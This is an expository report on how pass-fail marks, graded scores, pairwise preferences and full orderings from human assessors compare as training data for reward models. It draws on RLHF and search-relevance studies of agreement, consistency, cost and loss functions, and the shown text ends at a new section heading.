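# Pass-Fail, Graded and Ordered Human Judgements as Training Data for Reward Models

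## Pass-fail, grades and orderings: what each records and how it trains a reward model

A reward model scores the answers of another AI system. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its scores to train that system. This report uses "assessor" for anyone who supplies the judgements, whom the literature also calls an annotator, labeler, rater or judge. An assessor can mark each answer pass or fail, grade it on a scale, say which of two answers is better, or put a whole set in order. These formats may differ in how much information they hold, how consistently assessors use them, and how good a reward model they train. There is no particular reason to expect one format to be best on all three counts, since a format that requires more detail also gives the assessor more ways to be wrong. Researchers who evaluate search engines faced the same choice earlier, because they too pay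 people to judge how well a page answers a query.

The labels matter because the reward model stands in for the assessors during most of the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure, known as RLHF. A developer fine-tunes a language model on good example answers, fits a reward model to human comparisons of further answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Where the reward model is wrong, the language model can score higher without giving better answers, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

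According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reward models tend to memorise the wrong patterns in noisy preference data, and the language model then exploits them. The paper estimates the share of noisy labels in public datasets at 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP. The last figure is hard to take literally, because a two-way choice that is reversed half the time carries no information. If "noisy" means reversed, more than 350,000 comparisons in SHP would contain almost none. The estimates are better read as a warning that noise varies widely between datasets than as measured error rates.

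### What each format records

A pass-fail judgement is a yes-or-no verdict on one output taken alone. Some papers call it binary or pointwise binary. A graded judgement is a score for one output on a scale of three or more levels, such as 1 to 5.

A pairwise preference is a choice of the better of two outputs. Like a pass-fail label, it has two possible values, but it is relative, so an output can win even if both are bad. A strength label is a pairwise preference that also records how much better the winner is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, collected strength labels by having assessors choose from "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same" and the two matching options for B. An ordering ranks three or more outputs from best to worst. Two outputs are tied when the format leaves them unordered, either because they got the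 same label or because the assessor called them equal.

The word "cardinal" is used in conflicting ways. In search evaluation, a list of results that an assessor has arranged by relevance is sometimes called a "cardinal ordering". In measurement theory, which has distinguished scales by what their numbers mean since the psychologist S. S. Stevens's work of 1946, such a list is ordinal, because it shows that first place beats second and second beats third, but not by how much. A judgement is cardinal only if its differences have meaning, so that a gap of 4 is worth twice a gap of 2. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) uses the word more loosely, for any number that an assessor enters directly. Under that usage, a relevance rating from 0 to 100 is cardinal even if the step from 20 to 30 doesn't mean the same to the assessor as the step from 80 to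 90. Grades from 1 to 5 also look like cardinal numbers but are often only ordered categories.

### Five answers in every format

Five answers to one prompt, A to E, form ten pairs. A format "settles" a pair if the record shows which of the two answers is better.

| Format | Record | Pairs settled | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise preference | A over B | 1 of 10 | 1 bit |
| Pass-fail | pass, pass, pass, fail, fail | 6 of 10 | 5 bits |
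| Grades from 1 to 5 | 5, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 8 of 10 | 11.6 bits |
| Ordering | A, B, C, D, E | 10 of 10 | 6.9 bits |

With three passes and two fails, every pass ranks above every fail, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The grades leave only B tied with C and D tied with E, and the ordering leaves no ties.

The last column counts possible records. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. Five pass-fail marks have 2⁵ = 32 possible outcomes, or 5 bits. Five answers have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orderings, or log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits. Five grades on a five-point scale have 5⁵ = 3,125 possible outcomes, or about 11.6 bits. Grades can record more information than an ordering, even though they settle fewer pairs in the example, because they also record the level of quality. Grades of 5, 4, 4, 2, 2 and grades of 4, 3, 3, 1, 1 imply the same order but describe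 different sets of answers, and an ordering would look the same even if all five answers were useless.

These figures are upper limits that real labels usually fall short of. If nine answers in ten pass, a pass-fail mark carries about 0.47 bits on average, and five marks carry about 2.3. The three-two split was also the best case for pass-fail, since a four-one split settles four pairs and five passes settle none. Pairwise preferences do better than their one bit suggests if the pairs are well chosen. Seven comparisons are enough to sort five answers, provided that the assessor does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

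A bit count also doesn't show whether the record is right. Comparisons can be more accurate than scores, even though scores can be turned into an order and an order can't be turned back into scores. Shah and colleagues tested the two methods in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each task 100 people answered the same questions, some by entering numbers and some by choosing the larger of two. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors, with a tie as half an error. Direct comparison was faster and had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. Its error rate was 17% against 46% for distances between cities, and 6% against 18% for the areas of circles. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating image-search results, had no right answer, so "error" meant disagreement among assessors. The gaps there were small,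 at 29% against 31% and 22% against 27%. Judging a chatbot's answer is often more like rating a tagline than estimating a distance, so the larger gaps may not carry over.

The proposed explanation is that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites psychology experiments from 1971 that support this, in which people preferred one option in a direct choice but gave the other the higher number. If the explanation is right, the format changes the judgement as well as how much of it is recorded.

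Some theory covers when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for their lower capacity. Suppose n judgements are spread evenly over d items, and each score equals the item's true quality plus random noise with variance σ². Each item then gets n/d scores, and averaging them leaves an expected squared error of dσ²/n per item. For comparisons, the error shrinks with n and grows with d in the same way, but is multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that the better format depends on the noise in each format and the spread of quality, not on the number of judgements. Its upper and lower bounds are far apart, so it gives no sharp threshold. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

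Each format also has its own typical source of noise. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, argues that assessors break ties arbitrarily when forced to choose between near-equals, that having to score a doubtful case as either a 3 or a 4 creates an artificial gap, and that rewards built from yes-or-no checks are too coarse for fine ranking.

### From labels to scores

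A developer trains a reward model by choosing a loss, which measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels, and adjusting the model to make the average loss small. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y is an answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number t into a probability between 0 and 1.

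For pass-fail labels the basic choice is the logistic loss:

L = −z log σ(r(x, y)) − (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r(x, y)))

Here z is 1 if the answer passed and 0 if it failed. A score of 0 means a predicted 50% chance of passing, and a score of 2 means an 88% chance. If an answer with a score of 2 passed, the loss is 0.13; if it failed, the loss is 2.13. The score r, before σ turns it into a probability, can then serve as the reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, apply this method even to comparisons. They label the winner of each pair 1 and the loser 0, discard the pairing, and train an ordinary classifier on the individual answers.

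For grades the simplest loss is the squared error:

L = (g − r(x, y))²

where g is the assessor's grade. A prediction of 3 for an answer graded 4 costs 1, and a prediction of 2 costs 4. Squared error fits the picture of a grade as true quality plus bell-shaped noise: if that picture is right, the scores with the smallest squared error are also the scores that make the observed grades most probable. But it takes the grades as cardinal, with the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 4 to 5. An assessor who hands out 4s freely and keeps 5 for something exceptional breaks the assumption. Ordinal regression avoids it by using only the order of the grades.

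For pairwise preferences most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The loss for one comparison is then

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that the assessor preferred and y_l the one that lost. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13. An ordering can feed the same loss once someone breaks it into pairs, as OpenAI did with rankings of four to nine answers for its InstructGPT model. Strength labels call for a variant that demands a larger margin for a "much better" answer or scales the loss by the strength.

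Bradley-Terry training leaves something open that the other two losses pin down. Add the same constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. The constant cancels:

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

Scores of 3 and 1 give the first answer an 88% chance of winning, as do scores of 103 and 101, so no number of comparisons within that prompt can distinguish the two pairs. A score of 3 therefore does not show that an answer is acceptable, and those labels give no basis for comparing it with a 3 on another prompt. In practice one network scores all prompts, which links their levels somehow, but the labels do not constrain that link. Sun and colleagues favour comparing answers to different prompts, and enough of these comparisons would leave only one undetermined constant for the whole dataset. Pass-fail labels also constrain the overall level of the scores,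 because adding 100 to every score would predict that every answer passes, and the first fail would produce an enormous loss.

The missing level does not matter for the reinforcement learning step, at least in principle. Liu and colleagues' objective is the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times a measure of the distance from the starting model. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes this objective equally for every way of answering, so the best way stays the same. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model needs only the right order, since any transformation that keeps the order keeps the best answer on top. This is correct for a developer who samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, but not quite correct under the penalty, where the size of the gaps also matters. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving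 τ, and stretching some gaps more than others changes how far the language model moves towards each answer. The case for formats that record the size of the gaps therefore cannot be dismissed on the ground that only order counts.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

A claim that one format is more reliable than another may mean that different assessors agree more often, that the same assessor more often repeats a judgement when asked again, or that the resulting reward model is more accurate. Papers switch between these meanings, and a format can do well on one and badly on another.

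Agreement between assessors has the most developed statistics. Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, a two-option task like pass-fail. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and both choose "request" for 50, so they agree on 70%. But one of them uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%. Two people who labelled at random at those rates would already agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

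κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

where A_o is the observed agreement and A_e the agreement expected by chance. In the example κ = (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which looks a good deal less comfortable than 70%. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

For the same reason, raw agreement on two options is not comparable to raw agreement on five. Two assessors guessing at random agree half the time when there are two equally common labels and a fifth of the time when there are five. Suppose that assessors agree on 70% of pass-fail marks and 60% of five-level grades. If all labels are equally common, kappa is 0.40 for the pass-fail marks and 0.50 for the grades, so the grades show more agreement beyond chance despite their lower raw agreement. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others. If each assessor passes 95% of answers,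 they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance alone.

Plain kappa also puts grades at a disadvantage, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as much a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close grades. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average observed disagreement, with each disagreement weighted by its size, and D_e is the average expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the two common weighting schemes, linear and quadratic. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the largest possible disagreement has weight 1, a one-step disagreement has weight 1/4 in the linear scheme and 1/16 in the quadratic one. With only two labels, all disagreements are the same size and weighted kappa equals plain kappa, so a quadratic kappa for grades is still not directly comparable with a plain kappa for pass-fail marks. It seems safer to convert both to the same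 format first, as Shah and colleagues did when they turned scores into comparisons.

To compare orderings, researchers use rank correlations such as Kendall's tau. For lists without ties, tau is the share of pairs that two assessors put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. James warns that correlation is weaker than agreement, because an assessor who grades everything one point lower than a colleague still correlates perfectly with that colleague. This one-point offset adds noise to training with squared error but does not affect Bradley-Terry training on each assessor's own comparisons.

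Two assessors can agree closely and both be wrong because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, they may share a prejudice. A single assessor can also be consistent without being right. An assessor who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same judgement every time, yet not measure the same thing as a colleague who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

Many assessors are not even consistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first said "much better" and 58.6% when they had said "slightly better". One would expect stronger preferences to be more stable, but with 46 and 29 repeats, a gap of that size could be chance. The researchers left out the "slightly better"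 labels when they trained and tested their reward model.

Scores on a long scale can vary much more. Ghafouri and colleagues found one assessor who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That case is extreme, but when assessors rated the harmfulness of two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. A pass-fail format with its bar at 40 would have recorded the greeting's scores of 50 and 100 as the same result. Coarse formats can look more consistent just because they don't record such changes, so their higher repeat rates need not reflect better judgement.

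The accuracy of a reward model usually means the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. RewardBench, a public test of reward models, uses this measure. On 291 pairs with clear preferences, the model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reached 72.8%, against 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly. Accuracy depends on the test labels as well as the model. If assessors err independently on 15% of comparisons, they will repeat their own choices about three times in four, and a perfect reward model will match only 85% of their labels. The same reward model will score higher if the test labels are cleaner or the test keeps only the easy pairs. Reward models trained on different formats therefore have to be tested on the same pairs to determine which format produced the better model.

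## Web pages compared in pairs or graded one at a time

By 2008 some ranking algorithms for search engines learned from preferences, but developers usually inferred these from grades. If an assessor graded page A "Good" and page B "Fair", A counted as preferred to B. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) asked assessors for preferences directly, to find out whether people give them more consistently and more quickly than grades.

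Six Microsoft employees with experience of judging web pages took part. The researchers drew 51 queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine, most of them vague or open to several readings. For each query they collected the top five pages from Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, an average of 11.9 different pages. In one interface, assessors graded each page as Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect. In another, they saw two pages side by side and chose the better one. In a third, they did the same but could also mark a page as "definitely" better. Neither pairwise interface had a button for a tie. At least two people judged each query in each interface, and nobody saw the same query twice.

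### Agreement on grades and on preferences

Assessors often gave the same page different grades. When one assessor called a page Good, another did so 29% of the time and was more likely to call it Fair (35%). Over all five grades, assessors agreed about 43% of the time, with a kappa of roughly 0.24. Most disagreements were small, since the two grades were at most one step apart in 86% of cases.

To compare the formats, the researchers converted the grades into preferences. When one assessor preferred a page in a direct comparison, another preferred the same page 75 to 77% of the time. For preferences inferred from grades, the figure was 66 to 67%. Including pairs in which an assessor found both pages bad, overall agreement was about 74% for direct comparisons (kappa about 0.55) and 64% for inferred preferences (kappa about 0.37).

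Part of this gap depends on how one treats ties. Two pages with the same grade yield no preference, so the researchers assigned one by coin flip, as if assessors would agree on such pairs only half the time. They then varied this assumed rate of agreement. Direct preferences kept a statistically significant lead up to a rate of about 70%, while above 80% the inferred preferences were significantly more consistent. The true rate is probably low enough to favour direct preferences, because assessors agreed on about three quarters of the pairs they compared directly, and pages that share a grade should be harder to tell apart than the average pair. But the real advantage is probably smaller than it was with coin flips. A finer scale would also leave fewer ties, and later researchers tried this with up to 100 levels.

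The "definitely" option, an early strength label, worked less well. Assessors used it in about 7.5% of judgements. When one assessor called a page definitely better, a second agreed that it was definitely better only 25% of the time for preferences in one direction and 13% for those in the other, compared with about 4% by chance. The second assessor preferred the same page, definitely or not, in 87% and 81% of these cases, against about 72% for ordinary preferences. So "definitely" was a fair sign that others would make the same choice, but a poor measure of how large the difference was. Strength labels on AI answers, such as those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, may have the same weakness.

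### The cost of sorting

The median preference took 2.87 seconds and the median grade 6.33, and all six assessors were faster at preferences. One reason could be that they remembered the pages. After each choice, the interface kept the preferred page on screen and put a new one beside it, so assessors seldom had to read two new pages at once. Carterette and colleagues also timed only the judgements in which a page appeared for the first time. The median preference in those judgements took 3.89 seconds, still well below the median grade. But the other page in the pair was usually familiar, so this check doesn't show that people can compare two unfamiliar pages faster than they can grade one.

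Comparing every pair of pages can take longer per query than grading every page. Grading 15 pages, the most that any query had, takes about 95 seconds at 6.33 seconds per page. Those pages form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, and comparing all of them takes about 301 seconds at 2.87 seconds per pair, more than three times as long.

Many of these comparisons are unnecessary if an assessor who prefers A to B and B to C can be relied on to prefer A to C. The researchers checked every case where an assessor had preferred A to B and B to C, and the assessor also preferred A to C more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. No assessor fell below 98%. A sorting algorithm can therefore order n pages fully with a number of comparisons that grows with n log n instead of n². For 15 pages, n log₂ n is about 59.

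A "Bad" button further reduced the number of comparisons. Assessors could press it for a page that was irrelevant, spam or broken, and that page did not come up again, because the researchers assumed that every acceptable page would beat it. About a fifth of the grades in the grading interface were Bad, so the button removed many pages. With both sorting and the button, 15 pages needed about 40 comparisons, which would take roughly 115 seconds, only about 20% longer than grading. This time is probably a slight underestimate, because a shorter series of comparisons contains a larger share of first looks at a page, which take longer.

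The version that needs fewer judgements therefore combines a pass-fail filter, the "Bad" button, with an ordering of the remaining pages. One press of the button settles up to 14 pairs, so a mistaken press can get all 14 wrong. When one assessor had marked both pages of a pair as bad, another did so only 57% of the time.

The two methods can record similar amounts of information. Fifteen grades on a five-point scale hold at most 34.8 bits. If the assessor marks three of 15 pages as bad and orders the other 12, the judgements hold at most about 37.7 bits. Comparing pages takes 20% longer and raises the maximum by about 8%, so the better argument for comparisons in this study is that assessors agreed on them more often.

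### Crowd workers

These results came from trained people who judged all the pairs for a query themselves. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, repeated the comparison with workers on CrowdFlower, a platform like Mechanical Turk. They took 12 queries, with 12 documents each, from TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. At least three workers graded each document as non-relevant, relevant or highly relevant. Workers also compared all 66 pairs for each query, once with a forced choice and once with the option of calling the two documents equivalent.

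Workers again agreed more on preferences than on grades, but the difference was clear only when they had to choose one of the two pages. Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two assessors, was 0.50 for forced choices, 0.25 for preferences with ties allowed and 0.17 for grades. Merging the two upper grades into a single pass raised the kappa for grades to 0.27. The difference between grades and preferences with ties allowed was not statistically significant.

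The formats ranked in the same order when Hui and Berberich converted all the judgements to preferences and compared them with the grades of TREC's own assessors. Kappa was 0.53 for forced choices, 0.42 for preferences with ties allowed and 0.28 for grades. The figure for forced choices depends on another assumption about ties. TREC's assessors had given both documents the same grade in 216 of the 792 pairs, and Hui and Berberich counted the forced choices as agreeing on half of these. Without that credit, kappa for forced choices falls to 0.36, below the figure for preferences with ties. Giving no credit is too harsh, since a forced choice can never match a tie, but the lead of forced choices over preferences with ties is less secure than it first appears.

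With forced choices, 96% of triples were transitive after a vote among the workers on each pair, although different people had usually judged the three pairs. Random choices would make 75% of triples transitive. With ties allowed, only 75% were transitive, compared with about 45% for random choices with the same share of ties. Most of the failures were in triples with two or more ties, of which only 32% were transitive. Small differences can add up, so workers may judge A and B tied, and B and C tied, yet prefer A to C. A sorting method that treats ties as transitive would miss that preference.

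Comparisons were no longer faster than grades. Once workers had read the documents, they chose slightly faster, in 1.8 seconds against 2.6 for a grade. But they had to read two documents, so the whole task took 34 seconds on average, against 24 for a grade. At the median times of 19.6 seconds per grade and 25.3 per comparison, 15 grades would take about 293 seconds and 40 comparisons about 1,011. An ordering that took about 20% longer than grades in 2008 would now take about 3.4 times as long. The 2008 assessors could reuse their reading of a page in many comparisons, while a crowd worker typically judges only a small share of a query's pairs. Long AI answers are more like these documents than like pages that an assessor can judge in three seconds.

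Whether forced choices are better than optional ties is also unsettled. In *Preference-based Evaluation Metrics for Web Image Search*, Xie, Mao and colleagues (2020) had ten people compare 792 pairs of images in a laboratory. Five people had a tie option and five did not, and the study found that optional ties were better.

| Material | Format | Kappa | Transitive triples | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
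| Web documents | Forced choice | 0.50 | 96% | 34.2 s |
| Web documents | Ties allowed | 0.25 | 75% | 32.4 s |
| Images | Forced choice | 0.42 | 95% | 3.6 s |
| Images | Ties allowed | 0.54 | 91% | 3.2 s |

This may be because people can quickly see when two images are equally good, but waste time on an arbitrary choice if they have to make one. Assessors without a tie option took longer when the images were close in relevance, while those with the option showed no significant slowdown. Only five people used each format, so some of the difference in kappa may come from differences between the two groups. Xie and colleagues also offered "definitely" buttons in both formats. If these count as separate labels, kappa drops to about 0.32 with or without ties, so their assessors, like the six at Microsoft, had difficulty agreeing on how strong a preference was.

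### Ordering only the best answers

Much of the work in a full ordering goes into deciding positions that hardly matter, such as whether a page comes 11th or 12th. In *Assessing top-k preferences*, Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) used comparisons only to find and order the five best answers to each question. They started from 173 TREC questions for which assessors had already graded 29,350 passages from 0 to 4. The grades left large ties at the top. For a question about foods rich in iron, 55 passages had the highest grade, including a long list of suitable foods and a short description of broccolini.

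The procedure had three steps:

1. Take all passages with the highest grade for the question. If there are fewer than five, add the next grade down, and so on.
2. Have crowd workers compare each candidate with seven or eight others chosen at random, and drop those that do not win a majority. Repeat until nine or fewer remain.
3. Compare all the remaining pairs, at most 36, and rank the candidates by their number of wins.

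The first step left 2,673 candidates. The whole method took 15,349 comparisons at roughly 25 cents each, about half the number of grades already collected. Like the "Bad" button, it judges items coarsely one at a time before ordering them. Here too, the coarse step can lose good answers. Nearly a third of the answers that the crowd ranked first came from below the top grade, even though such answers were included only when the top grade had fewer than five.

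The extra comparisons made it easier to tell search systems apart. Clarke and colleagues scored each system by how closely its results matched the ideal order, then counted the pairs of systems whose scores differed significantly. The share of such pairs was 71.0% with grades alone and 76.5% when the top five were also ordered. They did not correct for the large number of tests, so both figures overstate how many systems really differ, but they are still useful for comparing the formats.

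The order at the top was not very reproducible. The researchers also picked a best answer for each question themselves, in a knockout tournament of 2,498 comparisons that would have taken about 27 hours at 39 seconds each. Their choice matched the crowd's on 36% of the questions and was among the crowd's top five on 82%. Some of the disagreement was a matter of taste, as the crowd seemed to prefer shorter, more direct answers. But crowds also disagreed with each other. Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, applied the same method to 50 other questions, at nearly 36 cents a comparison, and ran the last step twice. The two rounds shared a best answer on only 22 of the 50 questions.

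This is consistent with the high agreement on preferences in general, because the last step compares the candidates that are hardest to separate, and each round collected one judgement per pair. Yan and colleagues also simulated the method on 100 items, giving the better item a 75% chance of winning each comparison. It returned the best item in only about half of 1,000 runs, sometimes tied with others. A developer who wanted a dependable order at the top would have to pay for repeated judgements of the closest pairs. Choosing pairs well can still save money elsewhere. In *Preferences on a Budget*, Roitero, Checco and colleagues (2022) obtained good evaluations of search systems from a limited number of preferences, though the results depended on how they selected the pairs.

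Whether fine distinctions are worth collecting depends on the use. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compared the formats using OpenAI's GPT-4o model in place of human assessors. Where human grades separated a best document from a merely acceptable one, the model's pass-fail labels left the two tied in 77% of cases, while its pairwise preferences matched the human order in 71%. Yet on two of three datasets, ranking search systems by the pass-fail labels came closer to the human ranking than ranking them by the preferences. Ties between individual documents may matter little when results are averaged over dozens of queries. However, the human ranking was based on grades, which may have put the preferences at a disadvantage.

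### Training a ranker on the judgements

Carterette and colleagues used another method to reduce the number of comparisons to about one per page. To find out which of two search engines is better, they skipped every pair that both engines put in the same order, started with the pairs that would reveal most about the difference, and stopped when the engine that was behind could no longer catch up. They noted that this may not suit training data, because a ranking algorithm may need all the judgements. They left open whether direct preferences would train a better ranker than inferred ones.

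Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle (2008), in *A Test Collection of Preference Judgments*, made a first attempt at a related comparison. Assessors compared pages for 50 queries, with 50 pages per query, and could mark individual pages as not relevant. The researchers trained one simple ranker on the preferences and another on pass-fail labels derived from the same judgements, where a page failed only if an assessor had marked it as not relevant. They then tested both on the preferences for other queries. Among pairs that included a page from the ranker's top ten, the ranker trained on preferences ordered 60.0% correctly, compared with 58.4% for the one trained on pass-fail labels and 48.4% for a random ranking.

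The preferences were better on every summary measure, but the pass-fail labels alone gave 10.0 of the 11.6 points gained over a random ranking. This was despite the test using preferences as the truth, which should favour a ranker trained on them. However, both sets of labels came from the same judgements, so the experiment compares only the information in the two formats. If preferences are more consistent than pass-fail marks collected separately, that advantage would not show up in the results. The researchers also suspected that the long series of comparisons had tired their assessors and made the preferences noisier.

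## Relevance on 2, 4 and 100 levels

A finer scale helps only if assessors can use the extra levels consistently. In the early TREC collections, assessors marked each document relevant or not relevant to a topic, which is TREC's term for a search request with a written description of what the searcher wants. In *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC* (Sormunen, 2002), assessors regraded documents for 38 of these topics as not relevant, marginally relevant, relevant or highly relevant. About half of the relevant documents were only marginally relevant, meaning that they held little information on the topic.

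Roitero (2020), in *Cheap IR Evaluation*, examined how relevant a document had to be for TREC's assessors to pass it by merging Sormunen's four grades into two and comparing the result with TREC's labels for 805 documents. Roitero measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for numerical scales and any number of assessors. Alpha was 0.60 when marginal documents counted as relevant and 0.14 when they did not, so a TREC pass meant roughly "at least marginal". Later TREC datasets use grades from 0 to 3, although Arabzadeh and Clarke note that assessors may disagree about which grade to give and so need more detailed guidelines and training.

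### Discounted cumulative gain

Grades make it possible to reward a search engine for putting the best documents first. The usual measure is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. It gives each document a gain, often simply its grade, and divides the gain by a discount that grows with the document's position in the results:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here gᵢ is the gain of the document in position i. The discount is 1 for first place, 1.58 for second and 2 for third. Suppose a search returns one highly relevant document (grade 3), one marginally relevant document (grade 1) and one irrelevant document (grade 0).

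| Ranking | Grades in order | DCG from grades | DCG from pass-fail labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best document first | 3, 1, 0 | 3 + 1/1.58 = 3.63 | 1 + 1/1.58 = 1.63 |
| Best document second | 1, 3, 0 | 1 + 3/1.58 = 2.89 | 1 + 1/1.58 = 1.63 |

Both rankings start with two passes, so pass-fail labels do not distinguish them. To make scores comparable across topics, researchers divide DCG by the highest DCG possible for any order of the documents. This normalised DCG (nDCG) is 1 for the ranking with the best document first and 0.80 for the ranking with it second. nDCG@10 counts only the top ten results.

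nDCG treats grades as cardinal. With gains of 0 to 3, a highly relevant document is worth three marginal ones. Another common version uses 2ᵍ − 1 as the gain, where g is the grade. That makes a highly relevant document worth seven marginal ones and lowers the nDCG of the worse ranking to 0.71. The grades alone are no basis for choosing between the two versions.

### Two copies of the same document

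TREC collections contain many near-identical documents, such as mirrored websites and repeated news stories. Both copies should get the same label, so they can be used to test whether assessors are consistent with themselves. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson found the copies by text similarity. About 3% of the matches they inspected by hand were false. In 15 to 19% of the pairs with at least one copy labelled relevant, the assessor had labelled the other copy not relevant.

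Two of the collections, wt10g and gov2, had three levels: not relevant, partially relevant and highly relevant. The researchers measured the conflicts on all three levels, then merged the upper two.

| Collection | Pairs | Conflicts on three levels | Conflicts on two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| wt10g | 1,706 | 19% | 17% |
| gov2 | 12,484 | 24% | 19% |

Converting the grades to pass-fail was bound to remove some conflicts, but most remained because 82% of those in wt10g and 72% in gov2 were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", which the pass-fail version still separates.

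A higher bar would not obviously be better. The researchers' counts imply that, in each collection, 44% of the pairs with at least one "highly relevant" copy had a lower label on the other copy. The top grade holds information that a pass-fail label lacks, but assessors repeated it less reliably than they repeated a plain "relevant".

Some of the inconsistency seems to come from assessors changing their standard over time. In gov2, assessors judged an average of 213 other documents between two copies of a document when the labels conflicted, and 131 when they matched. The gap was significantly larger for conflicting labels in three of the five groups of collections. Scholer and colleagues also examined a procedure in which assessors searched for relevant documents themselves, so they probably judged similar ones close together. The conflict rate was 8%, compared with 16% under TREC's usual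 procedure for the same topics. Pairwise comparison may be less exposed to this problem, since the assessor can see the point of reference instead of having to remember it.

### Any positive number

There is no agreed best number of levels. In *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which psychology students judged bibliographic records on scales of 2 to 11 levels and felt most confident with seven. Maddalena and colleagues avoided choosing a number by using magnitude estimation, which psychologists developed for sensations such as brightness and loudness. The assessor may give the first document any positive number. If the next document seems half as relevant, it should get half that number. Ratios between scores should then be meaningful, which even a cardinal scale doesn't require.

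The study covered 4,269 documents, which were the top ten results for 18 topics from the systems that took part in TREC-8. Workers on CrowdFlower judged the documents in sets of eight, for $0.20 a set. At least ten workers judged each document, for a total of more than 50,000 judgements. Before starting, workers practised by judging the lengths of three lines and answered a question about the topic. Each set included one document that Sormunen's assessors had graded highly relevant and one they had graded not relevant, and workers could not finish while they had the two in the wrong order.

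One worker's 10 may be another's 100, so the researchers rescaled each score s:

s′ = s × γ / γᵤ

where γᵤ is the geometric mean of the worker's eight scores and γ is the geometric mean of all scores for the topic. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) If one worker gives four documents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 10, 20, 30 and 40, both sets become 3.2, 6.3, 9.5 and 12.6. The formula keeps the ratios but discards each worker's general level, even when that level was right. A worker who happened to get mostly poor documents would have all of their scores raised towards the topic's average. Including the same good and bad document in every set limits this error but does not remove it.

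On average, the scores rose with Sormunen's grades. When two documents had different grades, the scores put them in the same order 80% of the time, and 92% of the time if one was highly relevant and the other not relevant. For documents with different TREC labels, the figure was 86%. By the same measure, TREC's and Sormunen's assessors agreed 85% of the time. The workers' figures are somewhat inflated, because to finish each set they had to agree with Sormunen's assessors on a pair it contained. Agreement among the workers was modest, with an alpha of 0.32.

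When the workers disagreed with the experts, the experts were sometimes wrong. Maddalena and colleagues read 34 documents that the workers had scored far from what Sormunen's grades would suggest. The grade was clearly wrong in 14 cases and the workers' score in nine. In the other 11, the topic description was too ambiguous to decide.

Letting workers choose their own numbers also added noise. Workers favoured round numbers, especially 1, 2, 5 and 10. Since zero was not allowed, some gave irrelevant documents extremely small scores. For 23 documents, the highest score was at least 10,000 times the lowest, even after rescaling. In most of these cases, the workers seemed to be trying honestly to follow the instructions.

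### A slider from 0 to 100

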